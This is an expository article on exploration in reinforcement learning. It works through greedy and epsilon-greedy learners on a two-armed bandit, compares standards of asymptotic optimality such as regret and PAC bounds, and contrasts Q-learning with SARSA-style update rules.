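# Exploration in reinforcement learning: when a learner that explores becomes optimal in the long run

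## The learning problem, and the two ways exploration goes wrong

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. The program, called the agent, observes its situation, takes an action, and receives a reward, which is a number that is high when things went well and low when they did not. Its task is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. Nobody tells it which action would have been right. Applications include backgammon, elevator control, and the training of language models.

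An agent of this kind learns about an action only by taking it. It exploits when it takes the action that looks best on the evidence so far, and explores when it takes a different one to find out whether that evidence is misleading. Exploration usually reduces immediate reward, and it helps only if the agent later acts on what it found. An agent that explores too little can settle on a poor action and never discover the mistake, while one that never stops exploring never acts as well as its estimates would allow. Determining mathematically whether some strategy avoids both faults requires a precise model of the agent's world.

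### States, actions and values

The usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state (possibly random, with average $R(s,a)$), and the probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of taking each action.

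To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of future rewards. The standard choice multiplies a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. The value of a state under a policy $\pi$ is the expected discounted total from that state onward:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = E_{\pi}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \mid s_0 = s \,\right]$$

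Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction never ends, provided the rewards are bounded, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is fifteen steps away and 0.84 if it is seventeen steps away. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the interaction stops at the next step. At $\gamma = 0$, the agent considers only the immediate reward.

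The Q-value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected discounted total for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Q-values are more convenient than state values for an agent that has to choose, because it can compare the actions in front of it directly. Every MDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy, one that achieves the highest possible value from every state at once, and the Q-values of that policy, written $Q^*$, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

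$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{b} Q^*(s',b)$$

The value $Q^*$ of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. An agent that knew $Q^*$ could act optimally without planning ahead, by taking the action with the largest $Q^*$ in each state.

If the rewards and transition probabilities are known and the MDP is small, a computer can solve this equation directly. In reinforcement learning they are unknown, so the agent must estimate $Q^*$ from experience, and the actions it takes while learning affect the rewards and states that follow.

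### Acting and updating

Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, split a learning algorithm into two components. The learning policy picks the agent's actions while it learns, and may use everything that has happened so far. The update rule turns each new experience into revised estimates. A typical update rule moves the old estimate some fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a target computed from the latest experience:

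$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\, Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha \times \text{target}$$

With one state, no future rewards to discount, and $\alpha = 1/n$ on the $n$th try of an action, the action's estimated value is the running average of its rewards. Well-known rules such as Q-learning and SARSA differ in the target they use.

The separation matters because accurate estimates don't guarantee good behaviour. Singh and colleagues point out that Q-learning places no strong requirement on the learning policy beyond trying every action in every state infinitely often. Choosing actions uniformly at random meets this requirement, so an agent can learn $Q^*$ perfectly and still behave at random for ever.

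Three learning policies recur throughout the subject. The greedy policy always takes the action with the highest current estimate. The ε-greedy policy takes the greedy action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise draws one uniformly at random from all the actions, the greedy one included. Boltzmann exploration (also "softmax") grades its choices by the estimates themselves:

$$\Pr(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}$$

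The temperature $\tau$ sets how random the choice is. A high temperature makes the actions nearly equally likely, and as $\tau$ approaches zero the rule becomes greedy. Murphy compares the two randomized rules on pairs of estimates, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\tau = 1$. The rules take the action that looks worse with the following probabilities.

| Estimates of the two actions | ε-greedy | Boltzmann |
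|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 9.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 4.00 and 6.00 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 4.90 and 5.10 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The ε-greedy rule depends only on which estimate is larger. Boltzmann exploration also depends on the size of the gap, so the learner often tries actions with close estimates and rarely tries one with a much lower estimate. This is sensible if the estimates are roughly right, but the learner may hardly ever try a good action that it has underestimated. The amount of exploration also depends on the scale of the rewards, so a temperature that suits one problem can be useless in another.

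### Too little exploration

The simplest MDP has a single state, so actions affect only rewards. It is called a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine, and its actions are called arms. Suppose a bandit has two arms. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.6. Arm 2 always gives 0.5. Arm 1 is better by an average of 0.1 per step, but the learner does not know this.

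A greedy learner tries each arm once and then always pulls the one with the higher average, choosing arm 1 if they tie. Arm 2's average is 0.5 from the first pull and never changes. The learner therefore stays with arm 1 as long as arm 1's average is at least 0.5, meaning that arm 1 has paid 1 at least as often as it has paid 0.

Now keep a score that starts at zero, goes up by one whenever arm 1 pays 1 and down by one whenever it pays 0. The learner abandons arm 1 when the score first reaches −1. The score is a random walk with upward steps of probability 0.6. Let $x$ be the chance that such a walk ever gets one below its starting point. With probability 0.4 it does so at once. With probability 0.6 it first goes up, and must then come down two levels, one after the other, each with probability $x$. Hence

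$$x = 0.4 + 0.6\,x^2$$

which has the solutions 1 and 2/3. The walk drifts upward and has a positive chance of never falling below its start, so $x$ is less than 1 and the answer is 2/3. This is the gambler's ruin problem, for which lecture notes from Columbia University give the general formula: a gambler with $i$ coins who wins each round with probability $p > 0.5$, and loses with probability $q = 1-p$, eventually goes broke with probability $(q/p)^i$. Here $i = 1$ and the formula gives 0.4/0.6.

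So in two runs out of three the greedy learner permanently abandons the better arm. Once it switches to arm 2, it collects no more data on arm 1, whose average stays below 0.5, and it loses 0.1 on every later step. The runs that go wrong switch after five pulls of arm 1 on average, and 40% of all runs switch after the first pull. Such losses are usually measured by regret, the reward lost so far compared with acting optimally from the start. After 10,000 steps an unlucky run has a regret of about 1,000 and a lucky one has almost none. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes regret that grows in proportion to time, with a large variance between runs, as typical of the greedy rule.

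Making the learner pull arm 1 more times before judging it lowers the chance that the greedy rule ends up abandoning the arm, but no fixed number of pulls brings that chance to zero. Ten forced pulls reduce it from 67% to 41%, and a hundred reduce it to about 3.5%. The textbook argument against greedy choice considers only the extreme case in which every early sample of the good arm is a failure. For ten samples here, that case has a probability of 0.4 to the tenth power, about one in ten thousand, so almost all of the 41% comes from ordinary runs of bad luck. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) found that nobody had published a general result on the failure of the greedy rule, despite the enormous literature on bandits, and they gave one for two arms that does not depend on the extreme case.

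Another fix is to start with optimistic estimates. Kaelbling (1996), in *Greedy Strategies*, notes that strongly optimistic starting values can make a learner arbitrarily unlikely to abandon a good but unlucky action, though a measurable danger remains. If the learner credits arm 1 with five imaginary payoffs of 1 before the start, the score has to fall six levels instead of one, and the ruin formula gives a chance of abandonment of $(2/3)^6$, or 9%. Ten imaginary payoffs reduce it to about 1%. Banihashem and colleagues prove a similar limit for learners whose optimism comes from confidence intervals of fixed width. The chance of failure falls at best exponentially as the permitted optimism grows, so regret still grows in proportion to time for any fixed amount of optimism.

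Greedy choice sometimes works. Singh and colleagues list several successes, including the best backgammon program of its day and an elevator controller. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) explains exactly when it works in bandits where the learner knows beforehand that the true averages belong to some finite set of possibilities. Failure requires a "decoy", which is another possibility that is consistent with everything the learner sees while pulling the inferior arm, and in which that arm would be the best. In the example above, if arm 1 averaged 0.4, arm 2 would be the right choice and would still average 0.5, so a learner pulling only arm 2 could not tell the two cases apart. If the learner had known that the two averages add up to 1.1, pulling arm 2 would have revealed arm 1's average as well, and greedy choice would have been safe. But Slivkins and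 colleagues show that without a decoy the problem is easy for practically any reasonable algorithm, not just the greedy one. They also find that greedy choice fails for most bandit structures of interest.

### Too much exploration

On the same two arms, an ε-greedy learner with ε fixed at 0.1 eventually recovers from a bad start on arm 1. At every step it picks an arm at random with probability 0.1, so it pulls each arm at least 5% of the time, whatever its estimates are. It therefore keeps trying arm 1 even when that arm's average is below 0.5. Since it tries the arm infinitely often, the average converges to 0.6 by the law of large numbers. After some finite time the average stays above 0.5, and the greedy choice is correct from then on.

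The learner still draws an arm at random a tenth of the time. Half of those draws land on arm 2, and each loses 0.1 on average, so the long-run loss is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 a step. Over 10,000 steps the learner loses about 50, a twentieth of what an unlucky greedy run loses. But every run incurs this loss, and further learning can't reduce it because the estimates are already right. Adding arms lowers the maximum share of steps on which the learner can take the best one. With ten arms and ε = 0.1, it does so at most 91% of the time.

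A smaller ε shrinks the permanent loss but lengthens the delay. At ε = 0.01 the learner loses only 0.0005 a step in the long run, but if it starts badly it tries arm 1 only about once in 200 steps and may take a very long time to discover its error. Boltzmann exploration at a fixed temperature has the same fault, and on these arms it can be worse. With $\tau = 1$ and both estimates correct, it pulls the inferior arm 47.5% of the time, because a difference of 0.1 has little effect at that temperature. Setting $\tau$ near 0.034 would reduce this to 5%, but choosing that value requires already knowing the gap between the arms.

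Singh and colleagues weigh the drawback of constant exploration against its one benefit, which is that the learner can keep adapting. If arm 2's reward changed to 0.7, the ε-greedy learner would eventually discover it. In an environment that stays the same, there are no such changes to discover, and continued exploration only reduces the learner's reward.

### Whether one learner can avoid both

Reducing exploration to a fixed level leaves the second fault in place, and stopping it at a fixed time brings back the first. The remaining option is to explore less and less often without ever stopping. *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (Robbins, 1952) considers two coins of unknown bias, with a dollar for each head, and gives a rule that brings the average loss per toss toward zero whatever the biases are. The rule reserves infinitely many tosses for each coin in advance, spaced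 ever further apart, and uses the coin with the better record on all other tosses. For the arms above, one could reserve steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on for arm 1, and the step after each of these for arm 2. By step 10,000, this forces a hundred pulls of the inferior arm, for a total loss of 10, or 0.001 a step. By step 1,000,000, the loss from forced pulls is 0.0001 a step.

Robbins's argument covers a single choice that the learner faces repeatedly. In an MDP with many states, the learner's own actions determine which states it sees and so what it can learn. According to artint.info's *Exploration and Exploitation*, rewards may also arrive late, so early estimates may not reflect what an action is worth. An action's apparent value can depend on how well, or how randomly, the learner behaves afterwards. Can a learner in this setting explore enough to find the best action in every state and still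 end up taking those actions?

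## Choosing a standard: what optimal in the long run can mean

Whether a learner counts as optimal in the long run depends on whether one judges its estimates, the policy a user could read off those estimates, or the actions it takes. A learner can get the first two right and still act badly forever. There are also several standards for judging the actions, because "in the long run" can refer to every single run, an average over runs, or an average over time.

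### Estimates, policies and behaviour

The claim least directly about behaviour is that the estimates converge to $Q^*$ with probability 1. In a finite MDP, this implies that, with probability 1, the greedy policy is optimal from some finite step onward. Suppose that in every state the best action's value exceeds that of every worse action by at least $g > 0$. Once every estimate is off by less than $g/2$, no worse action can have the highest estimate, so the greedy policy is optimal. For the two arms of the last section, which average 0.6 and 0.5, the errors must stay below 0.05 for this argument to apply. The learner cannot tell when its estimates have become this accurate for good. The converse fails, since a learner that overestimates every value by the same amount still ranks the actions correctly.

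The classic convergence theorem for Q-learning establishes only these two claims. Singh and colleagues remark that the theorem gives no useful guidance on how to act during learning. A learner that chooses between the two arms by tossing a fair coin meets the theorem's conditions, and after ten million steps its estimates are nearly perfect, but its regret is about 500,000.

If the learner trains in a simulator, where lost reward does no harm, and the user then switches exploration off, only the final policy matters. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) describes a finite-time version of this aim, called best-policy identification, in which the learner stops after some number of episodes and is judged only on the policy it returns. But a system that learns while people rely on it has no separate training phase, so the standard has to cover the actions it takes while learning.

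### Behaviour that becomes optimal

Let $h_t$ be the history up to step $t$, meaning everything the learner has observed and done so far, and let $\pi$ be its learning policy. The quantity to watch is the gap

$$\Delta_t = V^*(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t)$$

Here $V^{\pi}(h_t)$ is the expected discounted reward from step $t$ onward if the learner carries on as it is, with all the exploration, errors and further learning that lie ahead. $V^*(h_t)$ is the most that any policy could expect from the same point, and in an MDP it depends only on the current state. A learner is asymptotically optimal if the gap goes to zero. Because the gap is random, "goes to zero" needs a definition. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proposed a strong and a weak one, and Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, compares these with convergence in mean:

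- strong: $\Delta_t \to 0$ with probability 1;
- in mean: $E[\Delta_t] \to 0$;
- weak: $\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} \Delta_k \to 0$ with probability 1.

A learner is strongly optimal if the gap converges to zero in almost every run. It is optimal in mean if the gap's average over many runs, taken at each step, converges to zero. It is weakly optimal if, in almost every run, the gap's average over all steps so far converges to zero. When rewards are bounded, strong optimality implies the other two.

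The comparison starts from the learner's current situation, so past losses do not count. Lattimore and Hutter point out the awkward consequence that an agent that has walked into an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there. The comparison also covers only the histories that the learner itself produces. Lattimore and Hutter contrast this with an older and much stronger property, called self-optimising, which requires the gap to vanish on every possible history, including ones the learner would never generate.

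The two arms are enough to distinguish the three versions. With $\gamma = 0.9$, pulling arm 1 forever has value 6 and pulling arm 2 forever has value 5. An ε-greedy learner with ε fixed at 0.1 and correct estimates has value 5.95. It fails all three versions because its gap from the optimal value settles at 0.05.

The timetable from the end of the last section forces a pull of arm 1 at each square-numbered step and a pull of arm 2 one step later. Once the learner's greedy choice is permanently correct, only the forced pulls of arm 2 lose reward. The gap is at least 0.1 just before such a pull and already 0.06 five steps earlier, because the value includes future rewards. These peaks never shrink, so the learner is not strongly optimal. It isn't optimal in mean either, because the peaks fall on the same steps in every run and averaging over runs doesn't remove them. But the peaks become rarer,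 and each forced pull of arm 2 adds at most 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + ... = 1 to the sum of the gaps. By step 10,000 there have been about 100 of these pulls, for an average gap of about 0.01. By step 1,000,000 the average is about 0.001. It keeps falling toward zero, so the learner is weakly optimal.

A learner that explores at random with fading probability, rather than on a fixed schedule, can be strongly optimal without ever ceasing to explore. An ε-greedy learner with ε = 1/t at step $t$ too explores infinitely often, with probability 1, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... is infinite. But $V^{\pi}$ is an expectation taken before the learner randomly decides whether to explore. The chance of drawing arm 2 at step $t$ is 1/(2t), for an expected loss of 0.05/t, and once the greedy choice has settled on the better arm, the discounted sum of all future losses is at most 0.5/t. The gap from the optimal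 value therefore goes to zero, and the learner is strongly optimal. Lattimore and Hutter write that a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop exploring, but they study deterministic policies, and Leike stresses that their impossibility result holds only for those.

To be strongly optimal, the learner must explore one step at a time. Suppose instead that at step $t$ it commits, with probability 1/t, to pulling arm 2 twice in a row. Before the random draw that decides whether it commits, the gap is small, as above. After the first of the two pulls, the second is certain to follow, so the gap is at least 0.1. This happens infinitely often in almost every run, so the learner is not strongly optimal. However, the probability that it is halfway through a pair at step $t$ is only about 1/t, so the expected gap goes to zero and the learner is optimal in mean.

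In a two-armed bandit, the second exploratory pull is unnecessary, but Leike describes an environment where a second exploratory step has a purpose. The agent can stay where it is and receive a reward of 1/2 per step, or enter a passage that gives no reward for two steps but may lead to a larger one. The way to the larger reward can open at any time without warning, so the agent has to keep going in to check. If the way is still shut, the best choice after the first step is to turn back at once. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent committed to both steps gives up at least 0.45 by continuing. Leike uses this example to show that Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible environment at random and follows that environment's optimal policy for a while, is optimal in mean but not strongly optimal.

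The timetable learner was weakly optimal without being optimal in mean. A learner can also be optimal in mean without being weakly optimal. Suppose a learner knows the right arm but divides time into blocks, each twice as long as the one before, and pulls arm 2 throughout the $n$th block with probability $1/n$. At any late step it is unlikely to be in one of these bad blocks, so it is optimal in mean. But bad blocks keep recurring forever, and by the end of each one the learner has spent about half of its steps so far, or more, on the wrong arm. This brings the running average of the gap back to about 0.5 or more. Leike concludes that neither standard implies the other and that both permit infinitely many bad mistakes. Optimality in mean permits them if their probability goes to zero, and weak optimality permits them if the share of time they take up goes to zero.

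Lattimore and Hutter defend the average over time because an agent must be free to make some serious errors to learn about its environment. They concede that the definition is somewhat arbitrary, since one could allow far fewer errors than a vanishing fraction, and say they chose the weakest version that still made sense. The coin-tossing learner shows that the strong version is achievable in the small MDPs studied here, so there is less reason to settle for the weak one.

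### When exploration has to continue

A learner whose exploration fades also loses its ability to detect change. Suppose the coin-tossing learner with ε = 1/t has run for a million steps, and arm 2 then becomes the better arm. With probability 1/2, no random draw lands on arm 2 before step 4,000,000. Someone who expects such changes may prefer a learner that explores at a constant rate, but would then need a standard that such a learner can meet.

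Singh and colleagues define a standard for an agent that never stops exploring. They fix in advance the probabilities $T(1) \ge T(2) \ge \dots \ge T(m)$, summing to 1, where $m$ is the number of actions. A restricted policy ranks the actions in each state and takes the one ranked $i$th with probability $T(i)$. For ε-greedy exploration, $T(1) = 1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon/m$ and every other $T(i)$ is $\varepsilon/m$. The optimal restricted policy uses the ranking with the highest expected discounted reward, given that the agent will explore this way forever. The definition does not cover Boltzmann exploration, which does not choose by rank alone.

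With two arms and ε = 0.1, there are only two rankings: putting arm 1 first yields 5.95, and putting arm 2 first yields 5.05. A constant-ε learner with correct estimates puts arm 1 first, so it follows the optimal restricted policy. It falls short of 6 only because it keeps exploring.

But constant exploration alone does not keep a learner adaptable. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their own convergence result is "somewhat self-contradictory" here, because it requires the step size $\alpha$ to shrink to zero, so the learner keeps exploring but can no longer learn from what it finds. The running averages in the two-armed example have the same problem. After 10,000 steps, the constant-ε learner has pulled arm 2 about 500 times. If that arm's reward then rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the average needs another 500 pulls, or about 10,000 steps, to reach 0.6. If the change came after a million steps,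 the average would need about another million to reach 0.6.

With a constant step size of 0.1, seven pulls would be enough, or about 140 steps. But a learner that keeps following changes cannot have its estimates converge. The estimate of arm 1 would keep fluctuating around 0.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.11, which is more than the original difference between the arms.

### Counting the losses

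What happens in any finite stretch of time doesn't affect a limit. Leike observes that an agent can be arbitrarily lazy and still meet such standards. For example, a learner that pulls arm 2 for its first million steps, and only then starts to learn, can be strongly optimal. Ruling this out requires counting losses as they occur, which is usually done in one of two ways.

Regret adds them up. After $T$ steps it is

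$$R(T) = \max_{\pi'} E_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] - E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]$$

which on the two arms is 0.1 times the expected number of pulls of arm 2. The lazy learner has a regret of 100,000 before it begins. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, it is called sublinear, and the average loss per step goes to zero. Unlike the gap, regret does not discount, and it compares the learner with a policy that was optimal from the first step. An agent stuck in a hell therefore goes on accumulating regret while its gap is zero.

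Leike proves that optimality in mean implies sublinear regret if the agent can recover from its mistakes and the discounting is suitable. The converse is false. With two arms that pay 0 and 1, a learner that pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has regret that grows only logarithmically, yet its gap to the optimal value just before each of those pulls does not shrink to zero. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, object that regret measures only the total loss, so in medical settings a few severe complications can count the same as many minor side effects. They also note that a learner with the best possible regret could still give infinitely many patients the worst treatment.

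The other way is to count bad steps, those at which the gap $\Delta_t$ exceeds a chosen accuracy $\eta$. (The literature writes ε for this accuracy, but here ε already stands for the exploration rate.) *Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees* (2012) attributes this measure to Kakade, who called it the sample complexity of exploration. A learner is PAC-MDP, for "probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes", if for any $\eta$ and $\delta$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the count stays below a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, $1/\eta$, $1/\delta$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$. The bad steps may occur at any time. Langford, in *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a variant that marks some actions as exploration afterwards and guarantees that all the others came from a nearly optimal policy.

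A learner can satisfy a PAC bound for one choice of $\eta$ and $\delta$ without becoming optimal, in two ways. First, the bound doesn't count errors within the accuracy $\eta$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 1.1$, a learner that always pulls arm 2 makes no counted errors, because its gap is exactly 1. Dann and colleagues report that many PAC algorithms do stop learning once they have found a policy within the chosen accuracy. Second, the bound allows the learner to fail with probability $\delta$. A learner that pulls each arm a hundred times and then always pulls the one that did better will settle on the wrong arm in some runs, though in fewer than one in ten. With $\delta = 0.1$ it therefore satisfies a bound of 200 bad steps, but its expected regret grows in proportion to time.

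Dann and colleagues also prove that the two measures conflict. On two-armed bandits whose arms pay 0 or 1, no algorithm can have both sublinear expected regret on every problem and a finite PAC bound at high enough accuracy. Suppose the arms average 0.6 and 0.5, and the learner has some chance of permanently abandoning arm 2 after finitely many pulls. In a second bandit, where arm 2 averages 0.7, those pulls could produce the same rewards by chance. The learner would then abandon arm 2 there too and lose an average of 0.1 per step forever. To keep expected regret sublinear in the second bandit, it must pull arm 2 infinitely often in the first. Each of those pulls is an error, so the PAC bound can't be finite.

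The proof counts pulls of the worse arm, which is the right count if the history determines the learner's next action. That count is not enough to judge a learner that randomizes its actions. The ε = 1/t learner pulls arm 2 infinitely often, but its policy, evaluated before each random choice, is within $\eta$ of optimal at all but finitely many steps.

Uniform-PAC is a standard designed to close these loopholes. It requires that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of episodes in which the learner falls short of optimal by more than $\varepsilon$ obeys a polynomial bound for every $\varepsilon$ at once, so the learner can't stop improving at some fixed level of error. A learner that meets this standard converges to optimal behaviour with probability at least $1-\delta$ and, if the bound is tight enough, has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ with the same probability. The standard is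 close to strong optimality and also limits how slowly the learner can improve, but it allows the learner to fail for ever in up to a fraction $\delta$ of runs.

Dann and colleagues found no existing algorithm that met their definition. Algorithms with good regret typically added a bonus for uncertainty that grew with the total number of episodes, which made them retry every action for ever. The bonus in their proposed algorithm depends only on how often the learner has tried the action. Their definition applies to learning in episodes of fixed length, and they leave extending it to unbroken interaction as an open problem.

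Uniform-PAC limits the number of bad steps but not when they occur. In *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) object that regret, PAC and Uniform-PAC all allow an arbitrarily bad policy at any given finite time. They propose a stricter measure that also covers performance at each moment, and show that a near-optimal guarantee on this measure implies near-optimal results on the others, but not the reverse. They also report that algorithms that explore through optimism cannot achieve this near-optimal guarantee.

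### The two-armed example against each standard

The table compares four learners on the arms that average 0.6 and 0.5, with $\gamma = 0.9$. All four estimate an arm's mean reward by its running average. "Timetable" is the learner with forced pulls at and just after the square numbers.

| Standard | Greedy | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1/t | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates converge to the truth with probability 1 | no | yes | yes | yes |
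| Greedy policy becomes optimal | in 1 run of 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Strongly optimal | no | no | yes | no |
| Optimal in mean | no | no | yes | no |
| Weakly optimal | no | no | yes | yes |
| Reaches the optimal restricted policy | no | yes | does not apply | does not apply |
| Sublinear expected regret | no | no | yes | yes |
| Finitely many steps with a gap above 0.01 | no | no | yes | no |
| Average regret after 10,000 steps | about 670 | about 70 | over 400 | about 60 |

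The last row does not follow the order of the others. The ε = 1/t learner meets every standard that applies to it, yet after 10,000 steps it has lost about six times as much as the learner with constant ε, because it has made only about five random draws of each arm. If arm 1 started badly, five more pulls are often too few to restore its average, and around 40% of runs are still on the wrong arm. All of them will eventually recover, but some will take an extremely long time. If ε fell as $1/\sqrt{t}$ instead, the learner would make about a hundred random draws of each arm in the same period and still be strongly optimal. The choice of a learner should therefore depend on its performance after a realistic number of steps as well as in the limit.

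The "yes" for constant exploration in the restricted-policy row depends on the example having a single state. With several states, an action also determines where the agent takes its next random step, and a random step that is harmless in one state can greatly reduce reward in another. An ε-greedy learner that has learned $Q^*$ perfectly can then rank the actions wrongly for an agent that keeps exploring, because $Q^*$ assumes that every later action will be the best one.

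## Choosing what to learn: Q-learning, SARSA and exploration-sensitive values

An agent can estimate an action's value assuming that it acts optimally from then on, or assuming that it keeps exploring. The update rule determines which of these values the estimates approach. The four rules below differ only in the value their targets assign to the next state.

### Four update rules

Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$. The target in Q-learning is

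$$r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)$$

This is a sampled version of the Bellman optimality equation, with one observed reward and one observed next state in place of the averages. The maximum is the estimated value of the best action in $s'$, whether or not the agent takes that action. If the agent keeps trying every action and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the estimates converge to $Q^*$. Kaelbling (1996), in *Q-learning*, calls the rule "exploration insensitive" because its limit does not depend on how the agent behaves while collecting data.

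SARSA(0) waits until the agent has chosen its next action $a'$, and then uses the value of that action:

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

The name lists the five things the update uses: state, action, reward, state, action. The zero marks the one-step member of a larger family, SARSA(λ). If $a'$ is an exploratory action with a low value, that value goes into the target. SARSA therefore estimates the value of taking $a$ and then following the agent's actual behavior, including its exploration.

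John (1994), in *When the Best Move Isn't Optimal*, proposed a rule for an ε-greedy agent that builds the exploration into the formula. With $m$ actions, the target is

$$r + \gamma \Big[ (1-\varepsilon) \max_b Q(s',b) + \varepsilon\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_b Q(s',b) \Big]$$

The bracket is the average value of the agent's next action.

SARSA is a sampled form of this rule. Averaging $Q(s',a')$ with the ε-greedy probabilities, $1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/m$ for the greedy action and $\varepsilon/m$ for each of the others, gives exactly the bracketed term in John's rule. SARSA instead samples one next action with these probabilities, so it estimates the same values but its targets are noisier.

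Expected SARSA extends the averaging to any policy $\pi$:

$$r + \gamma \sum_b \pi(b \mid s')\, Q(s',b)$$

This is John's rule if $\pi$ is ε-greedy and Q-learning if $\pi$ is greedy. The rule also covers Boltzmann exploration, for which John's formula would be wrong. *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Expected Sarsa* (van Seijen, van Hasselt and colleagues) reports that the rule converges under the same conditions as SARSA, and that its updates have lower variance, which allows larger step sizes and so faster learning. However, the program must know the probability of each action and sum over all actions at every update, which SARSA does not require.

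Singh and colleagues call an algorithm off-policy if it may update its estimates from actions the agent did not take, and on-policy if it learns only from the actions of the policy it is executing. By this definition, Q-learning is off-policy and SARSA is on-policy. Expected SARSA can be either, depending on whether $\pi$ is the policy the agent follows. An agent could choose half its actions at random while collecting data, but put $\varepsilon = 0.1$ into John's formula and learn the values for an agent that explores a tenth of the time. Plain SARSA can't do this because its targets depend on the action the agent took next. A proof that SARSA converges must therefore specify the exploration in more detail than a proof for Q-learning.

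When the learning policy is purely greedy, all four targets are the same (with $\varepsilon = 0$ in John's), because the next action is always the one with the highest estimate.

### An example: safe or edge

An example task has short episodes, fixed rewards, no discounting and two actions in each state. In the first state, "safe" gives a reward of 8 and ends the episode, while "edge" gives no reward and leads to a second state. There, "on" gives 10 and "off" gives −100, and both end the episode. The agent is ε-greedy with ε fixed at 0.1, so in each state the action with the higher estimated value has probability 0.95 and the other has probability 0.05.

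Once the agent knows the rewards in the second state, the rules give the following targets for "edge".

| Rule | Target for "edge" | Preferred first action |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | edge |
| SARSA | 10 with probability 0.95, −100 with probability 0.05 (average 4.5) | safe |
| John's rule | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−45) = 4.5 | safe |
| Expected SARSA | 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5 | safe |

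The Q-learning agent prefers "edge", since 10 is more than 8. It reaches the second state in 95% of episodes, chooses "off" in about one episode in 21, and earns 0.95 × 4.5 + 0.05 × 8 = 4.675 per episode. The SARSA agent prefers "safe". It reaches the second state only when it explores at the start, chooses "off" in one episode in 400, and earns 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 4.5 = 7.825.

Both agents have accurate estimates, because the value is 10 for an agent that will never explore again and 4.5 for one that will choose at random a tenth of the time. If the user switches exploration off after training, the Q-learning agent earns 10 per episode and the SARSA agent only 8. The right rule therefore depends on whether the agent will still be exploring when its rewards matter.

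The amount of exploration matters too. With a general ε, the second state is worth

$$10\,(1-\varepsilon/2) - 100\,(\varepsilon/2) = 10 - 55\varepsilon$$

which equals 8 at ε = 2/55, or about 0.036. Below that rate "edge" is the better first action even for an exploring agent, and all four rules prefer it. Another way to see the threshold is that choosing "off" instead of "on" costs 110, while "edge" offers at most 2 more than "safe". The detour pays only if the agent chooses "off" on fewer than one visit in 55. A designer who does not know the rewards in advance cannot tell on which side of such a threshold a given ε lies.

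The example exaggerates the difference for clarity. Singh and colleagues give a three-state MDP with $\gamma = 0.9$ in which, if the agent never explores, one action in a particular state is worth 75.8 and the other 74.9. When half of the agent's actions are exploratory, the second action becomes the better one, but only by 58.8 to 58.6. Singh and colleagues add that the difference can be greater in other environments. Their motivating case is a robot in a dangerous place, where an on-policy learner tends to avoid areas where exploring is risky.

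The SARSA agent's earnings rose from 7.825 to 8 when exploration stopped. Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, prove a general version of this result. If a policy is the best one for an agent that hands control to a fixed exploration policy with probability $\alpha$ at each step (an exploration rate, like ε here), then lowering $\alpha$ afterwards, partly or to zero, never reduces the policy's value. Someone who trains with exploration-sensitive values can therefore switch exploration off without making things worse, though the result may still fall short of the optimum, as 8 falls short of 10.

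The guarantee does not cover agents that explore by adding Gaussian noise to a continuous action, such as a steering angle. Suppose the reward is 1 when the action's absolute value is between 0.1 and 2, and 0 otherwise. With noise of standard deviation 1, the best action to aim for is 0, because the noise then moves the action into the rewarded range about 87% of the time. Without noise, aiming for 0 always gives a reward of 0. Shani and colleagues prove that such cases exist.

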